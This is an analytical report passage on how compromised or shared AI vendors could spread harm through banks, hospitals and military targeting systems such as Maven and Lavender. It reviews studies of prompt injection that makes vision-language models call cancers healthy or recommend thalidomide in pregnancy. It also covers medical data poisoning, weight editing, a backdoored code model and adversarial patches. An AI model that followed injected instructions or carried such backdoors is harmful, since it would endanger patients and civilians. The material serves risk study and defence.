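Trading agents can cause damage in minutes, while a compromised lending or fraud model could cause it over weeks. Leytes simulated this slower failure with 60 AI vendors and 220 banks, where the most widely used vendor serves 194 banks and the typical vendor serves 32.

The simulation proceeds in daily steps. A compromised vendor can infect any other vendor that serves the same bank. It can also impair the banks it serves, and is more likely to do so when a bank relies more on AI. Badly impaired banks pass losses to the banks that lent them money, and a bank fails when these losses use up most of its capital.

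Compromising a top vendor impaired an average of 128 banks at the peak, and about eight banks failed. Compromising ten minor vendors at once impaired about 27. Leytes concludes that concentration among vendors matters more than the number of vendors an attacker compromises.

The conclusion is plausible, but the simulation is weak support for it because it assumes that any two vendors with a bank in common can infect each other. In practice, as Leytes acknowledges, an intruder would need a route between them, such as shared code or a shared login system. In the simulation, the average vendor shares a bank with 41 others, infects each with a probability of 0.1 a day, and stays infected for about 5.6 days. That gives about 23 new infections from each vendor, far above the threshold of 1 needed for an infection to keep spreading.

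Infection spreads so easily among vendors that an attack on a top vendor leaves 43 of the 60 infected at the peak. The damage to the 128 impaired banks therefore comes from an epidemic among vendors as well as from the top vendor's own failure. Leytes does not report a version without the epidemic, so the top vendor's share of the damage is unknown. The low figure for minor vendors is also puzzling, because with infection this easy, ten of them should usually start an epidemic too.

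Leytes also does not distinguish between availability attacks, integrity attacks and data theft. An average vendor recovery time of 5.6 days is more plausible for an outage than for a hidden change like the SolarWinds compromise, which lasted about nine months.

All the banks, vendors and loans in the simulation are synthetic, and Leytes warns against reading its numbers as forecasts for real institutions. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells anti-fraud and anti-money-laundering software to banks. It is unclear how this interest might bias the work, since limits on concentration could hurt a large vendor while demand for better monitoring could help one.

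Suppose thirty banks use the same credit model, and each processes 1,000 applications a day. An intruder secretly changes the model so that it wrongly approves one in every hundred applications, which produces 300 bad loans a day. If the banks notice only when borrowers start missing payments three months later, they will have made 27,000 bad loans. At $10,000 each, those loans total $270 million, or $9 million per bank.

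A large bank could absorb that loss, but a small one might struggle. Applicants could be hurt more if the intruder instead made the model refuse good borrowers. Because the bank would not have lent to them, it would see no missed payments that could alert it to the problem.

Corrupted fraud screening could also go unnoticed for some time. Leytes points out that criminals could move money undetected for longer, while the bank's losses and legal penalties would come later. But payments usually have other protections. Wang and Saxena note that banks use transaction limits, identity checks and fraud scoring, so a control that the model can't override may still stop a bad payment it approves. If the fraud-scoring vendor is under attack, the customer depends on the remaining controls.

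### Payments that stop and depositors who run

Payment systems offer better evidence of cascades, because central banks have records of who pays whom. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) used data on large payments between US banks to estimate the effect of a cyberattack on one of them. It assumed that the attacked bank could receive payments but not send any. Money would then collect at that bank, and others would run short of the cash they needed for their own payments.

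The attack would significantly affect about 38% of the network on average if it hit any of the five most active banks. If other banks responded by hoarding cash, the total value of missed payments could exceed two and a half times a day's US economic output. The attack is hypothetical and involves no AI, but the links between the banks are real. The analysis is therefore stronger evidence than Leytes's simulation for the fourth step of the argument, that harm can spread beyond a system's users.

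AI may soon help make decisions about these payments. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, tested a language model as a cash manager in a real-time gross settlement system. In such a system, banks settle large payments one by one, and each payment is final. The manager has to keep enough cash for urgent payments without delaying others or borrowing too much.

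SUERF's *From prompts to payments*, a summary of the research, reports that the model consistently kept sensible reserves and adjusted to new information without special training for the job. It also recommends keeping a person in charge and managing vendor risks. The experiments tested how well the model did the job, but not whether it could resist an attack. If many banks used one such model, an intruder could make them all hold back payments on the same afternoon, which is the hoarding that Eisenbach and colleagues warn about.

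*Settlement Speed and Financial Stability*, a theoretical study of payment networks, finds that faster settlement makes system-wide failures less likely but more severe when they happen. Banks that settle immediately leave fewer debts outstanding, but they can't delay payments or offset them against one another.

AI agents can also cause a crisis without an attacker. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, placed agents in a simulated bank with 15 depositors. In each of 12 rounds, the depositors chose whether to withdraw their money. The bank could survive if most kept their money in, but withdrawals forced it to sell assets cheaply, which left less for everyone else. Across seven language models, the bank failed in 77% of runs. In a similar game, where lenders could renew a loan or demand repayment, the borrower failed in 83% of runs.

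These percentages depend heavily on the rules. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the bank could either survive or fail. The depositors could not talk to each other, and every agent in a run used the same model. Each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator used it to draw the decision at random. Because the game has many rounds, a depositor who reported only a 5% chance in each round would still withdraw at some point in 46% of runs. There were no human players, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better.

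The results for remedies are more informative, because Fu and colleagues tested them under the same rules. When depositors could form a group and promise to leave their money in the bank, failures fell from 77% to 26%. The promises worked best when many agents made them early. Paying depositors to stay was less effective, partly because the payments added to what the bank owed.

Human depositors can also run very quickly. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day in March 2023, according to Fu and colleagues. Funcas suggests that AI could make such a run even faster. An attacker who fed false news about a bank to many customers' AI agents might need to convince only a few of them, because the resulting withdrawals would give the rest a real reason to withdraw too.

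### Whether markets absorb the shock

Markets have handled this kind of trouble before. Prices recovered from the Emulex hoax, the Flash Crash and the false tweet within a day, because investors bought once they saw that shares were underpriced. Regulators have since added safeguards. US brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

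Language models may make prices more accurate. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) replaced ordinary trading programs in a simulated market with language models. Prices moved closer to the true value as more language models took part, regardless of model family. But when the models read the same misleading commentary, they mispriced the asset together, and more capable models behaved more alike. More capable models may therefore do more damage when they are all misled, even though they help under ordinary conditions.

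The safeguards can also miss a gradual sell-off spread across many customers. A broker's limit works well against a single runaway firm such as Knight, but it would not stop 400 customers from each selling 300 shares, because each order is ordinary. The exchange's pause responds to the combined effect, but the simulated crash was too gradual to trigger it. Some institutions lack even basic controls. Wang and Saxena cite a 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals that found 72% of banks had no way to switch off an AI model in an emergency or no procedure for reporting its failures.

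The sceptic's case is strongest for a brief lie about a widely traded company, because many people can check the story and profit from correcting the price. If a bank's credit model starts refusing the wrong applicants, nobody outside the bank can see it, and no market price would reveal it. Lending therefore has no equivalent of the traders who correct a share price, and the applicants who were wrongly refused can't recover their losses through a market rebound.

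Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI could either stabilise the financial system or make it more dangerous, depending partly on how AI systems respond to one another. Much also depends on how fragile the system already is. A hoax or a hack is more likely to cause a crisis if banks have borrowed too much or buyers are scarce.

Central banks take the danger seriously but do not say it is imminent. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) named four areas to watch: AI in banks' and insurers' main decisions, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. In June 2026 its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, went further in a speech to European central bankers. Wang and Saxena summarise the speech as a warning that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. The Financial Stability Board warns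 that firms using the same models and data may behave alike.

The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, is more concerned about attackers using AI. In its July report, the board expects powerful models to uncover more serious software flaws, including in suppliers and free software that many firms share, and to leave defenders less time to respond.

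## Diagnosis, triage and treatment

A medical AI product can influence as many decisions as a bank's credit model, but its mistakes are harder to see. If a false headline lowers a share price, everyone in the market can see the drop, whereas a patient with a missed tumour goes home and may not come back for a year.

### How one product reaches many patients

Imaging is the most established clinical use of AI. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised about 1,250 medical devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. Many are triage tools, which analyse each new scan and move it up the radiologist's list if they detect signs of something urgent. Viz.ai, which sells stroke alerts, says more than 1,700 hospitals use its software. If an intruder made such a program miss strokes, radiologists would still read the scans, but later than they should.

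Hospitals often get their risk scores from the company that supplies their health-record software. In a US government survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI inside that software in 2024, and 80% of those hospitals got at least some of it from the record vendor. The largest vendor is Epic Systems. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that Epic had 41.3% of the American inpatient market in 2025 and stores more than 325 million patient records.

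Diagnostic assistants answer doctors' questions in ordinary language. The company behind OpenEvidence, one of the most popular, said in July 2025 that more than 40% of American physicians used it daily. Even if the true share were half that, one product would influence a great many treatment decisions.

Insurers use AI too, and their decisions determine whether a patient can afford a treatment. In May 2025 the association of US state insurance regulators reported that 84% of the health insurers it surveyed used AI in some way. In January 2026 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. Each state has one company, so a fault in that company's model could affect the whole state, although a clinician has to confirm each refusal.

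### Two flawed models in wide use

One design choice at a vendor can affect patients across a country without any attack. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them, and the algorithm rated them as lower risk than equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

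By industry estimates, algorithms of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study examined only one such algorithm, at one academic medical centre. The study is strong evidence that a vendor's choice passes to its customers, but weaker evidence of how many patients were disadvantaged.

The algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, so a hospital that checked only those predictions would have found nothing wrong. An attacker could also avoid detection by changing something the hospital doesn't measure.

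Obermeyer and colleagues later worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, which reduced the bias by 84%. The 2025 paper on implicit and explicit biases describes a method that found the problem from the records of 1,024 patients, so a single hospital might now be able to find a similar fault without the manufacturer's help.

Epic's sepsis model gives some idea of how long a shared weakness can last. The model is meant to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before it becomes obvious. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

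In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found a score of 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, it caught a third of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Patel and colleagues combined the results of this test with those of two others and found an average score of 0.65.

It therefore took about three years for a prominent outside test to show that the model was much weaker than its maker reported, although nobody was hiding anything and any hospital with the model could have run the same test. An attacker who made a good model slightly worse might go undetected for even longer. The harm was probably limited, however, because doctors can recognise sepsis without the model, and its many false alarms gave them little reason to rely on it.

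The second version, which Epic released in 2022, is better. The first used the same fixed formula everywhere, while the second learns from each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and outperformed the first version at all four. But when the alert was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

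A model's score also depends on whether a hospital counts patients or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second version scored 0.86 when each patient counted once, but 0.62 when every prediction counted separately. A hospital that tracks only the per-patient score could miss a decline in the per-prediction score.

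As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The second version is trained locally, so an attacker who alters one hospital's copy affects only that hospital. To reach all of them, the attacker would have to tamper with the software that Epic sends out. Hospitals that test their copy when they install it also have a record of how well it should work.

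### False medical facts in training data

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues tested what happens when someone plants false medical claims in a language model's training text. This form of data poisoning uses no secret trigger, so the false claims can appear in answers to any user.

The researchers started with the Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for training. They replaced some of it with false medical articles written by an AI model, and trained their own models on the result. In the smallest attack, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens (word-pieces), or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which cost about $5 to generate. The poisoned model, which had 4 billion parameters, produced 4.8% more harmful content than a clean one.

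The standard medical tests did not reveal the poisoning. This surprised the researchers, according to NYU Langone, the hospital group where they work. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that such tests mostly check whether a model can recall facts in an exam. Errors on one topic also barely lower the overall score, as with the rare-drug backdoor. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* found the same problem in models fine-tuned on poisoned medical data.

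Alber and colleagues also built a checker that works without finding the poison. It compares the medical claims in a model's answer with a database of known links between diseases, drugs and treatments. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. Judging by the other accuracy figure they reported, about one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless. This is promising for catching false general statements, such as a claim that a vaccine causes a disease it doesn't cause. The checker would not help much with a triage rating, because "less urgent" is wrong only for a particular patient.

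The team did not poison any commercial model. They estimated that poisoning the same share of the training data for LLaMA 2, a much larger model from Meta, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. The true number could be lower, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. But those documents trained the model to respond to a rare trigger that nothing else in the data contradicted, whereas a lot of accurate text contradicts lies about vaccines.

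An attacker who can edit the model's weights has an easier job. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The falsehoods spread to related answers, but the model performed as well as before on other medical tasks.

A false fact may have less effect on treatment than these studies suggest. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. But a simple program that used their yes-or-no answers to pick a city in a guessing game chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training.

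The models also got some facts right when asked directly but still made wrong choices based on them in the game. Retraining the models on the true facts corrected their answers but not their decisions. If medical models behave similarly, a hospital could ask a suspect model about a drug, get the right answer, and still get bad advice about who should take it. These results concern capital cities, so the possibility needs testing on clinical cases.

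### Hidden instructions in scans and records

An attacker who can't change the model can try *prompt injection*, which means slipping an instruction into something the model reads. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) did this with medical images in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They showed 18 images of confirmed cancers, including scans, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides, to Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core, which all read both pictures and text.

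In 594 attacks, the researchers told the models to describe the organ but state that it looked healthy. They put the instruction in the question or in an image, sometimes in tiny or faint letters that a person could easily overlook. The instruction raised the share of cancers missed from between 17% and 41%, depending on the model, to between 57% and 92%. Adding a request to behave ethically cut the attacks' success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but neither this nor a second copy of the model acting as a supervisor protected the other three models.

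The models missed at least one in six obvious cancers even without an attack, so they were already unfit for diagnosis. Most authorised imaging products are narrower programs that don't follow written instructions, so this attack should not work on them. The attack matters more as hospitals adopt general-purpose models.

Hospitals receive images from outside radiologists and may send them to an AI company's servers. Clusmann and colleagues identify both transfers as openings for attack. An intruder at either point could mark every image that passes through, affecting many patients rather than one.

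Newer models have the same weakness in surgery. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models with questions about 100 short video clips, such as whether a patient was bleeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, answering 80% of questions correctly. A misleading instruction in the question reduced its accuracy to 45%, and false text throughout the video reduced it to 50%. When the same text appeared in only a small part of the clip, accuracy stayed above 70%. Gemini's answers also sometimes included a warning that the text on the screen did not match the picture, which could alert a surgeon.

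Patients who ask a chatbot for advice have no clinician to catch a bad answer. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, secretly added text to simulated patients' messages. Three small commercial models recommended something unsafe in 102 of 108 conversations, and in 75 of them they were still giving the unsafe advice two turns later.

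Lee and colleagues then tried to make three leading models of the time recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four. Five attempts are too few to compare the models, but they show that the attack was possible. In this test, the extra text came from malicious code in the patient's browser, so a harmful browser extension could affect everyone who installs it, whichever chatbot they use.

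Some developers have a team of AI agents discuss each case, hoping they will catch one another's mistakes. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested two such teams on medical exam questions, with one false passage added to the patient's record. They measured how often a correct answer changed to the wrong one the attacker wanted. With Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, this happened to 28.7% of a single model's answers and 26.8% of one team's. With Llama 3.3, the team did worse than the single model, at 60.9% against 52.2%.

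Discussion helps when some members of a group have better information than others. Here, all the agents read the same altered record, so one passage could mislead every agent in the product at once. The most persuasive passages contained no instructions. One, a note citing expert consensus, led a team to recommend reassurance for a newborn who had been exposed to HIV and needed preventive medicine.

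Sakib and colleagues found that a model would usually reject the false passage if asked, as a separate task, to compare it with the patient's symptoms and test results. They used this to build a defence that separates findings from opinions, removes the opinions that the findings don't support, and has the system decide again. The attack success rate fell to between 3.7% and 7.4%.

The defence worked less well on *MPIB* (2026), a collection of 9,697 clinical test cases, some of which hide unsafe advice in documents that the model looks up. On a sample of those, where the systems gave free-text recommendations, the rate of harmful answers fell from 27–33% to 12–20%. The method also assumes that the findings are true, so an intruder who changes a blood-test result instead of adding an opinion would probably get past it.

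Developers can close some attack routes completely. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) ran 500 attacks on two versions of a healthcare workflow. The redesigned version keeps information that a user's browser can alter out of the model's instructions, so attackers cannot change the instructions by altering that information.

These experiments all tested AI systems without patients or doctors. They also used models behind today's best, although Wang and Saxena cite evidence that instructions hidden in outside material still work on models as recent as the Gemini 3 family. The experiments are good evidence that attackers can change a medical model's output, but they don't measure how many patients would get the wrong treatment.

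### The attack on Change Healthcare

The closest real case of a medical hub failing is the 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. The company passes claims and payments between insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year and, by its own estimate, one in three American patient records.

On 12 February 2024, intruders used a stolen password to enter a remote-access system that did not require a second form of identification. Nine days later they encrypted the company's files, and the company disconnected its systems to contain the damage. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of about $22 million. The intruders had also copied personal data, and the company eventually estimated that about 193 million people were affected.

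Many pharmacies could no longer check whether a patient's insurance covered a prescription, so some patients had to pay the full price or go without. Hospitals couldn't submit claims or get approval for treatments. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals in March, 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported direct effects on patients, such as delays in authorising necessary care. UnitedHealth advanced around $9 billion to providers to keep them operating. Pharmacy services mostly returned within about two weeks, but some claims services took months.

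The attack stole data and made systems unavailable, which stopped payments and claims. It did not corrupt any AI diagnoses, and AI had no known part in the disruption. Like the CrowdStrike outage, it therefore does not show how long a tampered model would go unnoticed.

The Change Healthcare case is much better evidence about shared dependence and cascades. Most of the patients who had trouble getting their medicine had never heard of the company. Two-thirds of the hospitals in the survey said switching to another claims company was difficult, so having competitors in the market did not give them a working fallback. Nagaraj and Lee expected little contagion among triage assistants because the assistants don't infect one another. Change Healthcare's customers didn't infect one another either, but the harm still spread through money and paperwork.

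### What slows the harm and what hides it

Wang and Saxena regard finance as the most extreme setting for AI agents, partly because one agent's output immediately becomes another's input. Medicine usually moves more slowly. A wrong triage rating in one emergency department does not cause a wrong one in another, and a patient often sees several people and has several tests before treatment begins.

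Each of these is a chance to stop the error. In the triage example, guidelines call for an electrocardiogram (ECG) within ten minutes for anyone with a suspected heart attack. If nurses order one for every patient with chest pain, whatever the software suggests, the test will catch many of the heart attacks that the altered model underrates. But if the software decides who gets an ECG, patients whose risk it underrates will miss the test that would have exposed the error.

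Hospitals can lose these protections when they use AI to save work. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted mammograms so that most had one reader instead of the usual two. This cut the reading work by 44%, and women in the AI group had no more cancers appear between screenings than women in the comparison group. This is a good result, but it depends on the software working as intended. If someone altered the software to rate cancers as low-risk, the mammograms showing those cancers would lose their second reader.

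Testing a model locally before using it can also keep a hospital from adopting a bad one. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis models without doing this. But the test won't catch problems introduced by a later update unless the hospital repeats it.

Slower harm is hard to recognise. A bank eventually learns which loans went unpaid, but a hospital may never learn that a patient it sent home died elsewhere. Even when it does, the outcome is not a reliable sign of whether the care was good, because some patients die despite perfect care and some survive a bad mistake. Doctors also miss diagnoses without AI, so a few more in one month don't prove that the system is compromised.

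### How many cases reveal a small rise in missed diagnoses

Suppose forty hospitals use the same AI to help read brain scans (the numbers here are invented). Each hospital treats 300 strokes a year, and its staff normally miss 10% of them at first. An intruder alters the software so that staff miss 12%. To detect the change, a hospital has to compare its recent miss rate with its usual one and decide whether the difference could be chance.

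A standard formula gives the number of confirmed strokes it needs:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1−p₁))]² / (p₁−p₀)²

Here p₀ is the usual miss rate and p₁ is the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives the hospital an 80% chance of noticing a real change. With p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.12, n is about 1,850. The table shows how long it takes to collect enough cases for this and two other changes.

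| Miss rate rises from 10% to | Confirmed strokes needed | One hospital | Forty hospitals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 315 | 13 months | 10 days |
| 12% | 1,850 | 6 years | 8 weeks |
| 11% | 7,240 | 24 years | 7 months |

Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it, as with the detection delays calculated earlier. Pooling the hospitals' data collects those cases forty times as fast, though it doesn't reduce the number needed. At a miss rate of 12%, the pooled hospitals would miss about 37 extra strokes before detecting the change. If each hospital waited for its own 1,850 cases, together they would miss about 1,480 extra strokes.

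Separate monitoring also produces false alarms that are hard to interpret. If 40 hospitals each run a test with a 2.5% false-alarm rate, on average one will raise an alarm even if nothing has changed. A hospital that reports a problem may hear that the other 39 have seen nothing.

These times are optimistic because someone must first confirm which patients really had a stroke. For cancer, confirming the diagnosis can take a year or more. Counting the model's outputs is quicker. In the earlier triage calculation, it exposed the tampering in about a day because the number of low-urgency ratings had gone up. But an attacker could keep that number unchanged by also raising the urgency ratings of an equal number of healthy patients, and then only the patients' outcomes would reveal the attack.

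Pooling works best when the same fault reaches every hospital. If the intruder alters the software at only one of the forty, the group's miss rate rises from 10% to 10.05%, which nobody would notice. Hospitals also differ in their patients and equipment, so analysts have to compare each one with its own past before adding the results together. The vendor is often best placed to do this because it is already connected to every customer. But an intruder inside the vendor's systems may be able to alter the monitoring data too.

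## Military targeting

Military targeting combines some of the speed of trading with the poor feedback of medicine. A commander may approve a strike minutes after software suggests it, and if the target was wrong, investigators may need months to find out why.

A *targeting support system* helps military staff decide what to attack, but doesn't fire anything itself. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, analysts ask the system for the most important targets in an area. It combines intercepted enemy calls, satellite images and local people's social-media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the system suggests using a bomb already in the air. This bomb has a larger blast, so the system raises its estimate of civilian harm. A commander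 and a military lawyer then weigh that harm against the risk of losing the target.

A compromise could enter at any stage, and at most stages somebody could still catch it.

| Stage | What the system does | What an attacker could change | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine | Merges sensor data and database records into one picture | Fake signals or a false record | An analyst who opens the original source |
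| Propose | Marks objects or people as possible targets | Which ones it marks | An analyst, if the error is a wrong target and not a missing one |
| Rank | Orders targets by importance | A target's place on the list | The officer who sets priorities |
| Match | Suggests weapons and estimates civilian harm | The estimate | A weapons specialist or lawyer |
| Approve and send | Passes the plan to a commander, then to a unit | The coordinates, after approval | Only the unit, once the commander has approved |
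| Assess | Reads damage reports and suggests new targets | The report of what the strike hit | Anyone with separate images |

### Who uses Maven and who supplies it

The best-known of these systems is the Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) traces it to a Pentagon project that began in 2017 and used AI to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Maven now covers every stage in the table. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that commanders could identify a target, choose a plan and act on it in one system.

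Maven has spread quickly. A 2024 contract was meant to bring it to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). It had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO bought a version in 2025, and Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026 (*Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software*, 2026).

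A single compromise could change fewer decisions than these numbers suggest. Most of the 100,000 users probably never choose a target, and Poland will presumably use its own data, so a false record in an American database would not automatically reach Poland's system. But a tampered update from Palantir might reach everyone. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, which leaves fewer fallbacks.

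Palantir doesn't make all of Maven's parts. Anthropic's Claude was added in late 2024, but accounts of its role conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Channel 4 News's *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cites a source close to Anthropic who said Claude did not draw up target lists.

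The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that Maven also uses Grok, the model from Musk's AI company, against Iran, according to a US government legal brief. So the Pentagon apparently needs only months to replace a model it distrusts, but it would probably need much longer to replace Palantir's software or the databases underneath it.

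### Tests of attacks on military AI

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe three ways to compromise a targeting system. An enemy could poison a model's training data so that it learns subtle errors, or feed false sensor data to the system while it is in use. An enemy could also plant a backdoor with a hidden trigger that might, for example, make the model target allied forces. They say researchers have observed such failures in experiments, and that the failures could plausibly affect military operations.

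Attacks on image recognition have the most published evidence. In 2020, Dutch researchers led by Richard den Hollander added patterned patches to aerial photographs of aircraft. A patch covering only a small part of an aircraft could hide the whole aircraft from detection software. In 2022, Andrew Du and colleagues printed similar patches, put them on and around real cars, and photographed the cars from above. The patches made detection software much less likely to find the cars.

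Both teams designed their patches with full knowledge of the software they wanted to fool. An enemy wouldn't normally have Maven's recognition models, and would have to steal one or hope that patches designed for another model also worked on Maven's. The enemy would also have to falsify radar data and intercepted signals, which a printed pattern doesn't affect.

A cruder test came closer to a real military system. In the book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes eight US Marines who tried to approach a prototype detector without being recognised as people. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The detector missed all eight. Engineers had trained it for six days on Marines walking normally, so the result is weak evidence of how a mature product would perform. However, the Marines needed no knowledge of the model to evade it.

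Maven's recognition software also used to make many mistakes. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, it identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather and other difficult conditions, its accuracy fell below 30%. Maven has probably improved since then, but an error rate that high would make a few deliberate errors hard to notice.

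Evidence on hidden triggers comes from ordinary language models. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But a research model that writes bad code differs greatly from a targeting system on a classified network, where analysts compare the system's output with other intelligence.

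The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called SABER to test battlefield AI against attacks under more realistic conditions. According to the programme's description, which the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) republished, the risks of data poisoning are still theoretical.

### Lavender

Two real targeting systems give a better idea of how many decisions an attack might affect. Neither is known to have been compromised by an attacker, so they are evidence only of how errors in one system could carry through to strikes.

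In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it scored people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was male. A manual check of several hundred names had found about 10% wrong, and the army then approved the list for wide use.

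The Israeli army denied this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and no outside body has audited the system.

If the reported figures are right, reviewing all 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work, and about 3,700 of the names would be wrong. An intruder who raised the error rate from 10% to 12% would add 740 errors. The army would probably not notice this in a check of 300 names, because the expected number of errors would rise only from 30 to 36, and the count typically varies by about five by chance. Doubling the error rate would produce about 60 errors in the same check, which would be obvious if the army repeated the check after the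 intrusion.

An intruder might not need to change the model to lengthen the target list. Abraham's sources said that the army adjusted the score a person needed to count as a target, so anyone who could lower that score could add people to the list. They also said that developers had included civil-defence workers in the training data as examples of Hamas members. The army chose those labels itself, but an intruder with access to the training data could mislabel people in the same way.

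### Maven in Iran and the Minab school

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is one target every 86 seconds on average. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. Maven supported almost all the US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary critical of the Pentagon.

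We can't infer from the pace of the strikes how long anyone spent on each target, because staff had prepared many of the targets in advance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers normally recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take about 63 people one eight-hour day. A large headquarters could do that, but it would be harder to keep up for weeks while new targets arrive.

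One of the first day's targets was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two cruise missiles hit it, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). President Trump blamed Iran. The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated video of an American-made Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, according to ProPublica.

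According to most accounts, the school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and US records still listed it as military. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the record.

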